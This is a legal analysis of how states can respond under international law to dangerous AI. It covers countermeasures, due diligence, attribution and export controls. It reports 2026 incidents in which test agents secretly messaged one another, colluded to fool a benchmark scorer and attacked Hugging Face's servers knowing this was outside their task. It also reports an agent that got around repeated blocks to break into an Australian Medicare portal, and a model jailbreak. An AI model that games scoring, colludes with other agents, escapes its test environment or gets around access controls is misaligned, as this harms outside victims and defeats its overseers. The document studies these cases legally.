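# Collective and individual state responses to dangerous AI under international law

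## Who can make a state stop developing dangerous AI?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. States make most of it by treaty and some by custom, which is practice they follow because they believe the law requires it. No world legislature makes these rules, and no world police force enforces them. When a state breaks one, the response must come from other states or from a body that states have created and given authority over themselves.

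A few countries host the companies that build the most capable AI systems, but the harm those systems could do would not be confined to those countries. If a government declines to stop a project on its territory that its neighbours consider dangerous, the neighbours can judge for themselves whether it has broken the law and respond alone or with allies. This is decentralised enforcement. In central enforcement, they go to a body with authority over its members, above all the UN Security Council, and leave it to decide whether and how to respond. Each route has its own conditions, and a state that does not meet them may itself break the law.

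### Legal equals, and no automatic court

The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, is based on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Tonga and the United States are equal in law despite their difference in military power, so neither has authority over the other. Likewise, a French court cannot close a laboratory in Brazil. The UN has no general power to do so either. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars it from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council order sanctions or authorise force.

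The International Court of Justice, a bench of 15 judges in The Hague, settles legal disputes between states, but only if the states involved have consented. A worried state therefore cannot sue the home state (the state on whose territory or under whose jurisdiction an AI system is developed or run) there unless the home state has agreed to the Court's jurisdiction. States can consent for a single dispute, through a clause in a treaty (more than 300 treaties have one), or by a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance towards other states that have made one. These declarations may exclude whole categories of dispute. The Court cannot open a case on its own initiative, and companies and private citizens cannot bring one. Its judgments bind the parties, but if the loser ignores one, the winner must resort to self-help or the Security Council.

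*Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by European and Chinese lawyers, argues that states need some lawful means of self-help where no central authority can protect each state's interests. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* considers harm done by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. It lists three possible consequences for a state in breach: proceedings before an international court, countermeasures by the injured state, or a decision of the Security Council. Geopolitical divisions often prevent the Council from acting.

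### Two events of 2026

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do, or will soon be able to do, that could cause severe harm across borders, either because someone misuses the system or because it escapes its developers' control. A limited escape occurred in July 2026.

To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, each supposedly sealed off from the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in shared internal software, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had tasks that a defect in the benchmark had made impossible, and they worked together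 to fool the automated scorer instead. This led some 700 of them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and run their own code on its servers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

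The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that no human knew of the break-in or approved it. But the agents never copied themselves elsewhere. Their weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's own computers, so somebody with lawful access to the building could have cut the power as a last resort. A foreign government watching the attack would have had no such access. It could have asked the home state to act, put pressure on it, or acted in its territory without its consent, and the law treats these options very differently.

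The method used in the July attack was not limited to one country's networks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from investigators whom OpenAI let onto its premises for six days, on terms that allowed the company to redact non-public information.

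On 5 December 2026 the rival American laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic announced together that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Cryptography scrambles data such as bank transfers and private messages so that outsiders cannot read it. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the flaws. The case involved no attack, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,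 had confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use.

People in every country rely on internet cryptography, so a method for breaking some of it matters to all of them. In December, two US companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had such a method. Kurir's *Amerikanci drže Evropsku uniju "u mraku"*, a Serbian summary of a Politico story, describes European officials who had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. Even the US government may have had limited control. The National Security Agency, the US codebreaking service, asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report relayed in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' joint statement suggests that they continued.

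It is hard to name a rule of international law that a state breaks by developing dangerous AI. The danger lies in how someone might use the capability, but the best-known remedies in international law require a breach.

### Wrongful acts and injured states

The main text on those remedies is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly created to codify international law, took up the subject in 1949 and finished in 2001. The Articles distinguish primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must and must not do, for example on force, trade or pollution. Secondary rules determine what follows when a state breaks a primary rule: whether the state is responsible,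 what excuses it has, who may complain and what they may do about it. The Articles contain only secondary rules, so they have no rule about AI or any other technology.

The Articles are not a treaty. The International Law Commission (2001) submitted them to the General Assembly, which only took note of them. Courts and governments still treat much of the text as customary law, which can bind states that have not signed a treaty. How much of the text is custom remains an open question, because the Commission described its work as both codification of existing law and "progressive development", which means extending it. The European and Chinese members of Chen and colleagues' group agreed that the law of countermeasures is custom, but Brazil has asked whether the Commission went beyond custom in that area.

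Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes under international law. Failing to act can be enough. Attribution means treating the conduct of particular people as the state's own. Soldiers, ministers and regulators routinely act for the state, but a private company normally does not. A foreign victim of something like the July attack would therefore struggle to argue that the United States had hacked it. Just Security makes the same point about AI agents in general. The victim would have to argue that the government failed to act, typically in breach of its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states.

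States do not all have the same standing to complain. A state is injured if the wrongdoer owed the obligation to it individually, or if the breach specially affected it. Some obligations, called *erga omnes* obligations, are owed to the international community as a whole, so every state has a legal interest in them. The International Court of Justice gave examples in its 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, including the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. There is no clear list of these obligations, as Chen and colleagues observed, and it is debatable whether they include any duty concerning dangerous AI.

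### From unfriendly acts to armed force

The mildest response is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as ending aid or refusing to sell a product. It doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong. A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful, but is excused because it responds to another state's prior breach and aims to end it. The same act can be either, depending on the acting state's obligations. If a state stops exporting AI chips to the home state and never promised to supply them, this is retorsion and needs no legal justification. If a trade treaty obliges it to let the chips through, stopping them is a breach unless it qualifies as a countermeasure. It qualifies only if the home state has actually committed a wrongful act. An honest but mistaken belief that it has is no defence, and a breach that is about to happen is not enough.

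When a danger is nobody's fault, a state facing it may be able to plead necessity, which excuses breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. For example, a government might plead necessity if it breached a telecommunications treaty by cutting all data traffic with a country where an AI system was spreading out of control.

Armed force falls under stricter rules. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A state cannot justify force as a countermeasure or, on the prevailing view, by pleading necessity. The Charter allows force in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it.

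Under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It must report to the Security Council at once, and its right to act lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. How early self-defence may begin has long been disputed. Anticipatory self-defence, against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun, has serious support among states and scholars. Preventive force, against a danger that is not imminent but may arise later, has much less. An AI capability that nobody has yet used in an attack looks, on its face, like the second kind of danger.

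The Security Council can act without finding that a state has broken the law. Under Article 39, it need only determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A threat to the peace, the lowest of the three findings, is enough, so the Council could in principle act on a capability like December's even though no government had done wrong. It may order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications, or turn to military action under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. To act, it needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it.

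### Three meanings of "collective"

In Article 1 of the UN Charter, the word "collective" in "effective collective measures" refers to the UN acting as a body. The Security Council decides for all the members, and all of them, including the great majority who had no vote, must carry out its decisions.

In Article 51, "collective self-defence" means that allies help a victim. The victim and its allies make the judgment themselves, without needing a higher body to authorise them first. Writers on cyber operations often use "collective countermeasures" similarly, for countermeasures that one state takes at the request of an injured state. "Third-party countermeasures" then usually means those a state takes because the breached obligation was owed to everyone, or to every party to a treaty. Chen and colleagues warn that usage is unsettled and some writers use the terms interchangeably. They also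 think it sounder to assume that neither practice is lawful yet.

Finally, many states sometimes take similar steps at the same time. This happened in early December 2026, after US agencies called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency told companies and public bodies to switch promptly, an EU spokesman said Europe shared the American assessment, and Britain also called for urgent action. The British advice kept to the NCSC's existing timetable, with the highest-priority work due by the start of 2031. Legally, each authority was advising its own public, though their responses may have looked like joint action.

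Whether enforcement is central or decentralised depends on who decides, not on how many states take part. If forty states impose sanctions in parallel, or come to a victim's aid, each still judges the case for itself, and their number gives them no authority over the home state. The main legal routes compare as follows.

| Route | What triggers it | Who decides | What it permits | Force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
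| Retorsion | No legal trigger | Any state, for itself | Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as refusing to sell chips | No |
| Countermeasure | A prior wrongful act by the home state | The injured state; the right of others to join in is in dispute | Suspending obligations owed to the home state | No |
| Plea of necessity | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, and no other way to protect it | The state in peril, at its own risk | Breaking an obligation while the peril lasts | No |
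| Self-defence (Article 51) | An armed attack; whether an imminent one suffices is in dispute | The victim, with any allies it asks for help | Necessary and proportionate force, until the Security Council acts | Yes |
| International Court of Justice | A legal dispute that both states have consented to bring before it | The Court | A judgment binding on the parties | No |
| Security Council (Chapter VII) | A threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | Binding sanctions or military action | Yes |

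## When does dangerous AI put a state in breach of international law?

A government that wants to take countermeasures must first identify the obligation that the home state has broken. No treaty in force limits the capabilities of AI systems, so the complaint has to rest on general duties that states and courts developed for other dangers, such as factory fumes, naval mines and greenhouse gases.

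### Having a dangerous capability

In 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that international law limits a sovereign state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming and training the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and American officials had defended the policy partly by pointing to Nicaragua's military build-up. An AI system that can find software flaws or help design a pathogen is not always a weapon. But if a state may buy as many tanks as it likes, it is hard to see how it breaks the law merely by hosting a model that somebody might misuse.

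States have used treaties to outlaw the possession of particular weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, stockpile or keep biological weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear ones. A government that used AI to develop a biological weapon would breach the Convention by developing the weapon, not by possessing the AI model. In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on the risks of AI. It is meant to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its drafters deliberately kept it general. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that it does not specifically address the danger of human extinction.

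Possessing dangerous AI can become a breach if the home state uses it to threaten others. The UN Charter's ban on force also covers threats, and the ICJ said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that told a neighbour to give up territory or lose its power grid to an AI-run attack would break this rule. Possessing the AI without making a threat would not, so the existence of the method for breaking internet cryptography that two American laboratories announced in December 2026 did not in itself put any state in breach.

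### The duty to take reasonable care

Due diligence is the most promising basis for a complaint, because it applies to what a government lets others do. It grew out of an arbitration over a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, which sent sulphur dioxide over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, held Canada responsible and imposed controls on the smelter.

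In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held that every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors had died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the Court concluded that Albania must have known about them, since it kept a close watch on the channel, and that it should have warned approaching ships. Control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but a victim state may rely on indirect evidence because it cannot investigate there. Foreign governments are in much the same position with AI laboratories, whose logs and unreleased models they cannot inspect.

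In both cases the harm had already happened. With AI, neighbouring states would like to act before it does, so the ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is more useful. The judges unanimously held that customary law requires states to use all the means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system. This is a duty of conduct, so compliance depends on whether the government took appropriate measures, such as making and enforcing rules, gathering scientific information, assessing risks, and notifying and consulting other states. The Court measured risk by the probability or foreseeability of harm and its severity, and it expected more of states with greater means. It added that a government may be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, even though their emissions are not its own acts.

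If the same reasoning holds for AI, a home state has to do what a government with its resources and knowledge could reasonably do, but it does not have to guarantee that no model will ever escape. This might require a lot of a state with several leading laboratories, including mandatory tests before and during training, inspections, and warnings to other countries when something goes wrong.

It is unsettled whether a state's duty of due diligence extends to dangerous AI. Just Security says only that the duty "arguably" covers AI agents developed or deployed on a state's territory. On that view, it would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as governments, and would cover malfunctions as well as misuse. But Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific duty of due diligence in cyberspace. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles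 on preventing cross-border harm apply even when the probability of disastrous harm is low, which suits AI well. But they concern harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so they might apply to a laboratory that let a model help build a pathogen, but probably not to one whose model stole files.

Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that must prevent an event breaches its duty when the event occurs. In 2007 the ICJ applied this rule to genocide, holding that a state that fails to take preventive steps is responsible only if genocide follows. On that reading, neighbouring states cannot claim a breach of due diligence until the dangerous AI has caused harm. A state can, however, breach a procedural duty before any harm occurs. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road beside the San Juan river without first assessing its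 environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. A home state that never assessed a hazardous training run could be in breach in the same way, if the duty to assess extends to AI.

In its climate opinion, the Court also classed the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system as an *erga omnes* obligation, because all states have an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. A state may therefore demand that the wrongdoer stop even if it has suffered no special injury itself. This reasoning applies only partly to AI. Servers and cables mostly lie on some state's territory, and a break-in at one company harms particular victims. An AI system spreading out of control through every country's networks would look much more like a threat to a commons, but no court has said so. Advisory opinions are also not binding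 on states, though they are influential.

### Must states already regulate catastrophic risk?

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the premise that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of this, but experts generally agree that it is above zero. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, more than a third thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

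Druzin and colleagues next invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that when an activity may cause serious and irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. The principle comes mainly from environmental law, but they contend that it has become a general principle of international law, binding even without a treaty on the particular danger, and that it now extends to existential risks of every kind. The right to life under human rights law bars governments from killing people arbitrarily and also requires them to take steps to protect people from threats that come from others. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this duty to protect, read together with the precautionary principle, requires governments to regulate now.

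The first weak point is the status of the precautionary principle, whose exact contours lawyers still dispute, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. The ICJ has used it cautiously. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, it accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a treaty but refused to shift the burden of proof onto the state running the activity. In the climate opinion, it treated precaution as one factor shaping due diligence. Druzin and colleagues need precaution to play a larger role, helping to create an obligation to regulate AI where no treaty does.

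Because the probability of extinction is unknown, a duty of precaution also cannot determine how much regulation is enough. If the chance of extinction this century is one in ten thousand, the expected loss among eight billion people is 800,000 lives, which would justify considerable expense. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 800 million, and stopping development altogether might be reasonable. Under that duty, a government may not use its ignorance as an excuse for doing nothing, but it still doesn't know which probability is correct. And if any risk above zero triggered the duty, it would apply to a great many technologies, and perhaps also to *not* building AI that might prevent a pandemic.

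A human rights claim over harm abroad also requires that the state's duties extend to people outside its territory. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, obliges each party to protect people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, reads this clause broadly and said in 2018 that states must prevent activities on their territory from taking lives abroad if the effect is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The United States has long read the clause narrowly. China, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba's AI laboratories, has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. Just Security writes that the duty to prevent human rights harms from AI agents applies within a state's borders and "arguably" beyond them.

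The argument still supports a modest duty to act. A government that hosted leading laboratories, knew that serious people feared a catastrophe and did nothing would be hard to defend under either the right to life or due diligence. A government that had passed even weak rules could say that it had acted and that international law leaves the choice of measures to it. So the argument is better suited to pressing governments to legislate than to proving the definite breach that a countermeasure requires. Since its publication, the argument has become stronger for harms short of catastrophe. After the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a government can foresee, without relying on the precautionary principle, that agents under test may break into outside servers.

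### When a laboratory's acts count as the state's own

All these duties concern a government's failure to control others. To claim that the state itself did the harm, one must show that the harmful conduct is attributable to it. The Articles on State Responsibility provide several grounds for attribution, four of which matter most for AI.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | An AI example |
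|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organs of the state, at any level | An army unit or a government laboratory runs the system |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they use that authority | A company runs border control with AI under a statute |
| 8 | People who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | An intelligence agency tells a laboratory to attack a foreign network |
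| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government endorses an escaped agent's attack and keeps it going |

A private laboratory's conduct is usually not attributable to the state. The laboratory is not a state organ, and training a model is not an exercise of governmental authority, even if the laboratory sells the model to the army. Article 8 is also hard to satisfy. In the *Nicaragua* case, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but the ICJ did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it had no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. A subsidy, a licence or a large defence contract gives a government much less influence over a laboratory than the United States had over the contras.

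Under Article 11, a state must do more than approve of private conduct to adopt it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the ICJ held that this decision made the occupation an act of the state. A home state that merely defended its laboratory in public would not have adopted the laboratory's conduct.

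Most frontier models belong to private companies, but the position is different when a government runs the system itself. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that a state that deploys AI for cyber operations is likewise responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Marques gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that was reportedly aimed at particular industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. On this reasoning, a government that released an agent without adequate testing could not escape responsibility by saying that the agent had chosen the target, and only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation of the system by someone else might break the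 chain of causation.

### Is unauthorised access enough to violate sovereignty?

Sovereignty gives a state exclusive authority over its territory. Foreign police who make an arrest there without permission violate its sovereignty even if nobody is hurt. Governments disagree about whether hacking into a computer is a similar violation. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three groups.

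France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, take the strictest view. They hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful, whatever its effects. Most Western governments accept that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace, but they find a breach only where an operation causes physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions such as elections and tax collection. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of cyber law by experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre, takes the same approach. Britain and the United States have kept the most freedom to act. Britain does not accept that sovereignty has yet become a separate rule for cyber operations. The United States says that such operations may break international law "in certain circumstances" and has not taken a position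 beyond that.

Britain relies instead on the ban on intervention, which all states accept. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, unlawful intervention means coercing another state on matters it is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Using AI agents to stop a country from holding an election would qualify, but secretly copying its files would not, because the country could still decide those matters freely.

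National interests explain much of the disagreement. African states have mostly been targets of cyber operations, so they would lose little under a strict rule, but it would make much of the daily work of British and American intelligence agencies unlawful. Kurosaki thinks that AI is changing these interests. If a foreign service copies the weights of an American model, the model keeps working and nothing is damaged, so there may be no violation under the effects test and no ground for countermeasures. Secret corruption of training data is also hard to address under this test, since the damage may show only months or years later. Governments that call their AI systems strategic assets now have a reason to want the stricter rule.

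Kurosaki also believes that customary law is moving that way. The number of states behind the strict view supports this, but the practice of the main cyber powers does not. Kurosaki points out that China denied hacking US government personnel records and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, and that neither claimed a right to carry out such operations. The ICJ has held that a rule survives when a state breaks it without claiming a right to do so. But intelligence services deny their operations whether or not they consider them illegal, so a denial is weak evidence of what a government thinks the law is. For now, the victim of an intrusion may consider it unlawful while the state that carried it out considers it lawful.

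### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI had not meant to release, and it ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told a briefing in New York that the agent met repeated blocks and found a way around them (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

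The model ran commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It copied internal files and wrote files of its own. The company's accounts differ on whether the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or similar keys. In its first email to Services Australia, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had done so. Its public statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Neither account reports access to anyone's medical records.

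OpenAI found the intrusion in August, while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It reported the intrusion on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing an address where members of the public send security tips. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted before a parliamentary inquiry that Australia might never have known about the intrusion without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

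The intrusion was almost certainly not an act of the United States. OpenAI is a private company, no law gave it governmental powers over Australian statistics, and the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered the hack. There is also no sign that the American government later adopted it as its own.

Without attribution, there is no violation of sovereignty by the United States either, since even the African Union's strict rule concerns access by a state. If an American agency had run the same model, getting past the blocks would have been enough for a violation in the view of France and the African Union. Australia would have had a weak case under the effects test, because the agent damaged no equipment and is not known to have deleted anything. Australia did close the portal and move its data to more secure systems, according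 to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. It could call this a loss of functionality, although the closure was its own precaution. Publishing health statistics is government work, but the agent did not stop anyone from doing it. There was also no unlawful intervention, because there was no coercion.

This also matters for due diligence, because the Corfu Channel duty concerns acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government that follows the effects test could argue that the agent would have infringed no Australian right even if a state had been running it. The low level of harm is another obstacle, and Albanese later called the direct implications minor. Australia would also have to show that the American government knew, or should have known, that OpenAI's tests endangered foreign networks. That would be difficult to show for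 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack drew attention to the problem. Nothing public suggests that the government knew of this particular intrusion before OpenAI did.

Australia would have a stronger argument about what the home state could have done. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims. A home state that leaves this choice to the companies may not be taking reasonable steps to protect other states.

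Lawyers would argue most about foreseeability. Just Security cautions that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and that an agent's actions may be unpredictable. Marques argues that a government can foresee a type of accident without foreseeing the particular one, although the argument concerns systems that states themselves deploy. If that is right, each incident strengthens the claim that the next was foreseeable. In June 2026 the United States could plausibly say that nobody had expected an agent looking up drug spending to hack a foreign government's server. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and after these disclosures the United States could not plausibly say so again.

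Australia does not appear to have made any claim against the United States. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, an injured state has to give the wrongdoer notice of its claim, and the complaints Australia made public went to OpenAI. Albanese telephoned Sam Altman, its chief executive, to express "extreme concern", set up a task force and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed a crime. He also raised the data breach at the UN General Assembly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* reports that a few days earlier Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. Australia had no basis for countermeasures against the United States without an established breach of international law.

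By November, the federal police had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A prosecution would also have faced a problem similar to attribution. The relevant offences require intention or knowledge, which an AI agent cannot have in law, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company had it.

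Australia decided to change its own law. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that AI companies would have to report incidents quickly and let outsiders check their models, and that a new regulator could penalise those that refused. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent. This would hold the company to a standard close to the due diligence that international law requires of its home state.

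## What may a state do on its own without using force?

Australia's new rules will bind AI companies that do business there, but not the US government. OpenAI could leave the Australian market and keep testing its agents. A state that wants a company's home state to change its policy has to put pressure on that state. Legally, it is safest for the state applying pressure to withhold something it never promised to provide.

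### Chips for sale and chips for rent

A state may carry out an act of retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful, without giving warning or proving that the other state broke the law. It may recall its ambassador, leave a joint research programme or stop selling a product, as long as no treaty or customary rule obliges it to continue. Few such acts would do much harm to a country rich enough to host a leading AI laboratory. Stopping chip sales is an exception, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors and only a few countries can design or make them.

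In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented capacity abroad was on course to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

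In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted the renting of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give these companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of combined computing power, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips that had already left the United States, so a Malaysian data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer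 may need US permission to use machines it already owns.

Refusing to sell a chip is plainly retorsion if no treaty requires the sale. An order to a Malaysian company about a chip in Malaysia is harder to classify, because a state normally regulates only what happens on its own territory and what its own nationals do. The United States claims the power to give such an order because the chip contains American technology. It made a similar claim in 1982 to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and the United States lifted the controls within months. The rule's basis in American law is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its export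 regulations.

The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry said it would take "countermeasures" if the United States persisted. Governments often use the word for any retaliation, but in the legal sense China could take countermeasures only in response to an American breach. The ministry complained that the rule ran counter to understandings between the two presidents, but this does not establish a breach, since leaders can reach understandings without binding their countries.

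### The order that switched off two Anthropic models

A home state can withhold AI models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two have the same capabilities, but Fable, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, and feared that hostile actors could use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

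In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It still complied with the directive, and because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, it switched both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the department's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.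 Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department fairly regularly sends private "is-informed" letters about chip exports to China, but had never issued one this broad. According to Mayer Brown, treating an AI model itself as a controlled item, and remote use of it as an export, was also new. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

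The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it announced the end of the controls on both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

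The order probably broke no obligation to other countries, whatever its standing in American law. No treaty gave Canadians or Germans a right to use Fable 5. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on services mainly protect foreign companies that want to sell in a country, not foreigners who want to buy from it. With one letter, the home state took a model away from users worldwide, whereas a foreign government could at most have banned it in its own market. But the order dealt only with access, and Anthropic still had both models, so an order like this offers no protection against a model that escapes from the laboratory's computers.

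### The security exception in trade law

Chips are goods, and the WTO's rules on goods are stricter. The main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids most export limits other than duties, including those imposed through licences. It also requires each member to treat the other members alike. A control aimed at one member is therefore open to challenge, and China challenged the American controls in December 2022. A notice from the US trade negotiator's office (USTR), *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the case as pending. The case has never reached a panel, the group of trade experts that hears a WTO dispute. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the legality of the controls "a surprisingly close call".

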